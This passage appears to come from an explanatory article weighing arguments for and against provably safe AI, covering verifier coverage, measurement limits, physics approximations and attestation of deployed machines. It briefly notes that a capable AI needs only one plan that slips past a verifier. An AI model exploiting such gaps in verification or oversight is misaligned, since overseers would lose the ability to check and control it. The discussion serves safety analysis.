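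Proponents of provably safe AI also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, accurate models of the world must be possible. This isn't very reassuring, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while the verifier has to cover everything the policy might do. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that no verifier can use.

### Measuring the physical world

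Dickson's remaining objections concern measurement. He cites a 2022 simulation of a single very simple cell that covered only 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Google's map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes.

The tank controller doesn't need precise measurements, because its proof allows for an error of 2 litres and it takes a new reading every minute, which keeps errors from building up. If a prediction is never corrected, an error of 2 that doubles at every step grows to more than 2,000 after ten steps. Dickson's objection is therefore much weaker for controllers that can keep measuring and correcting than for a machine that has to predict, before making a virus, what the virus will do over several years.

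*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worried that a revision of physics could make a safety proof irrelevant. Omohundro thinks that existing physics covers everything in ordinary life. But commenters on Dickson's post note that nobody can in practice calculate how water freezes from fundamental physics alone. Engineers instead use approximate models based on experiments, so a proof about such a model depends on those experiments.

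Omohundro's best reply is that engineers should design machines that they can verify. They can add a drain and a simple valve to a tank to make it easier to model, just as a programmer can rewrite code that a type checker rejects. But software is only one source of failure in physical machines. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to about 40%.

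The proof also has to describe the machine that someone uses. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily tell whether a DNA synthesiser has the circuits described in its proof, or whether an online chatbot is the one that its company verified. Attestation, in which hardware signs a report of what a machine is running, can help, but that hardware may be compromised. Dickson therefore expects such guarantees to require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies may refuse to allow.
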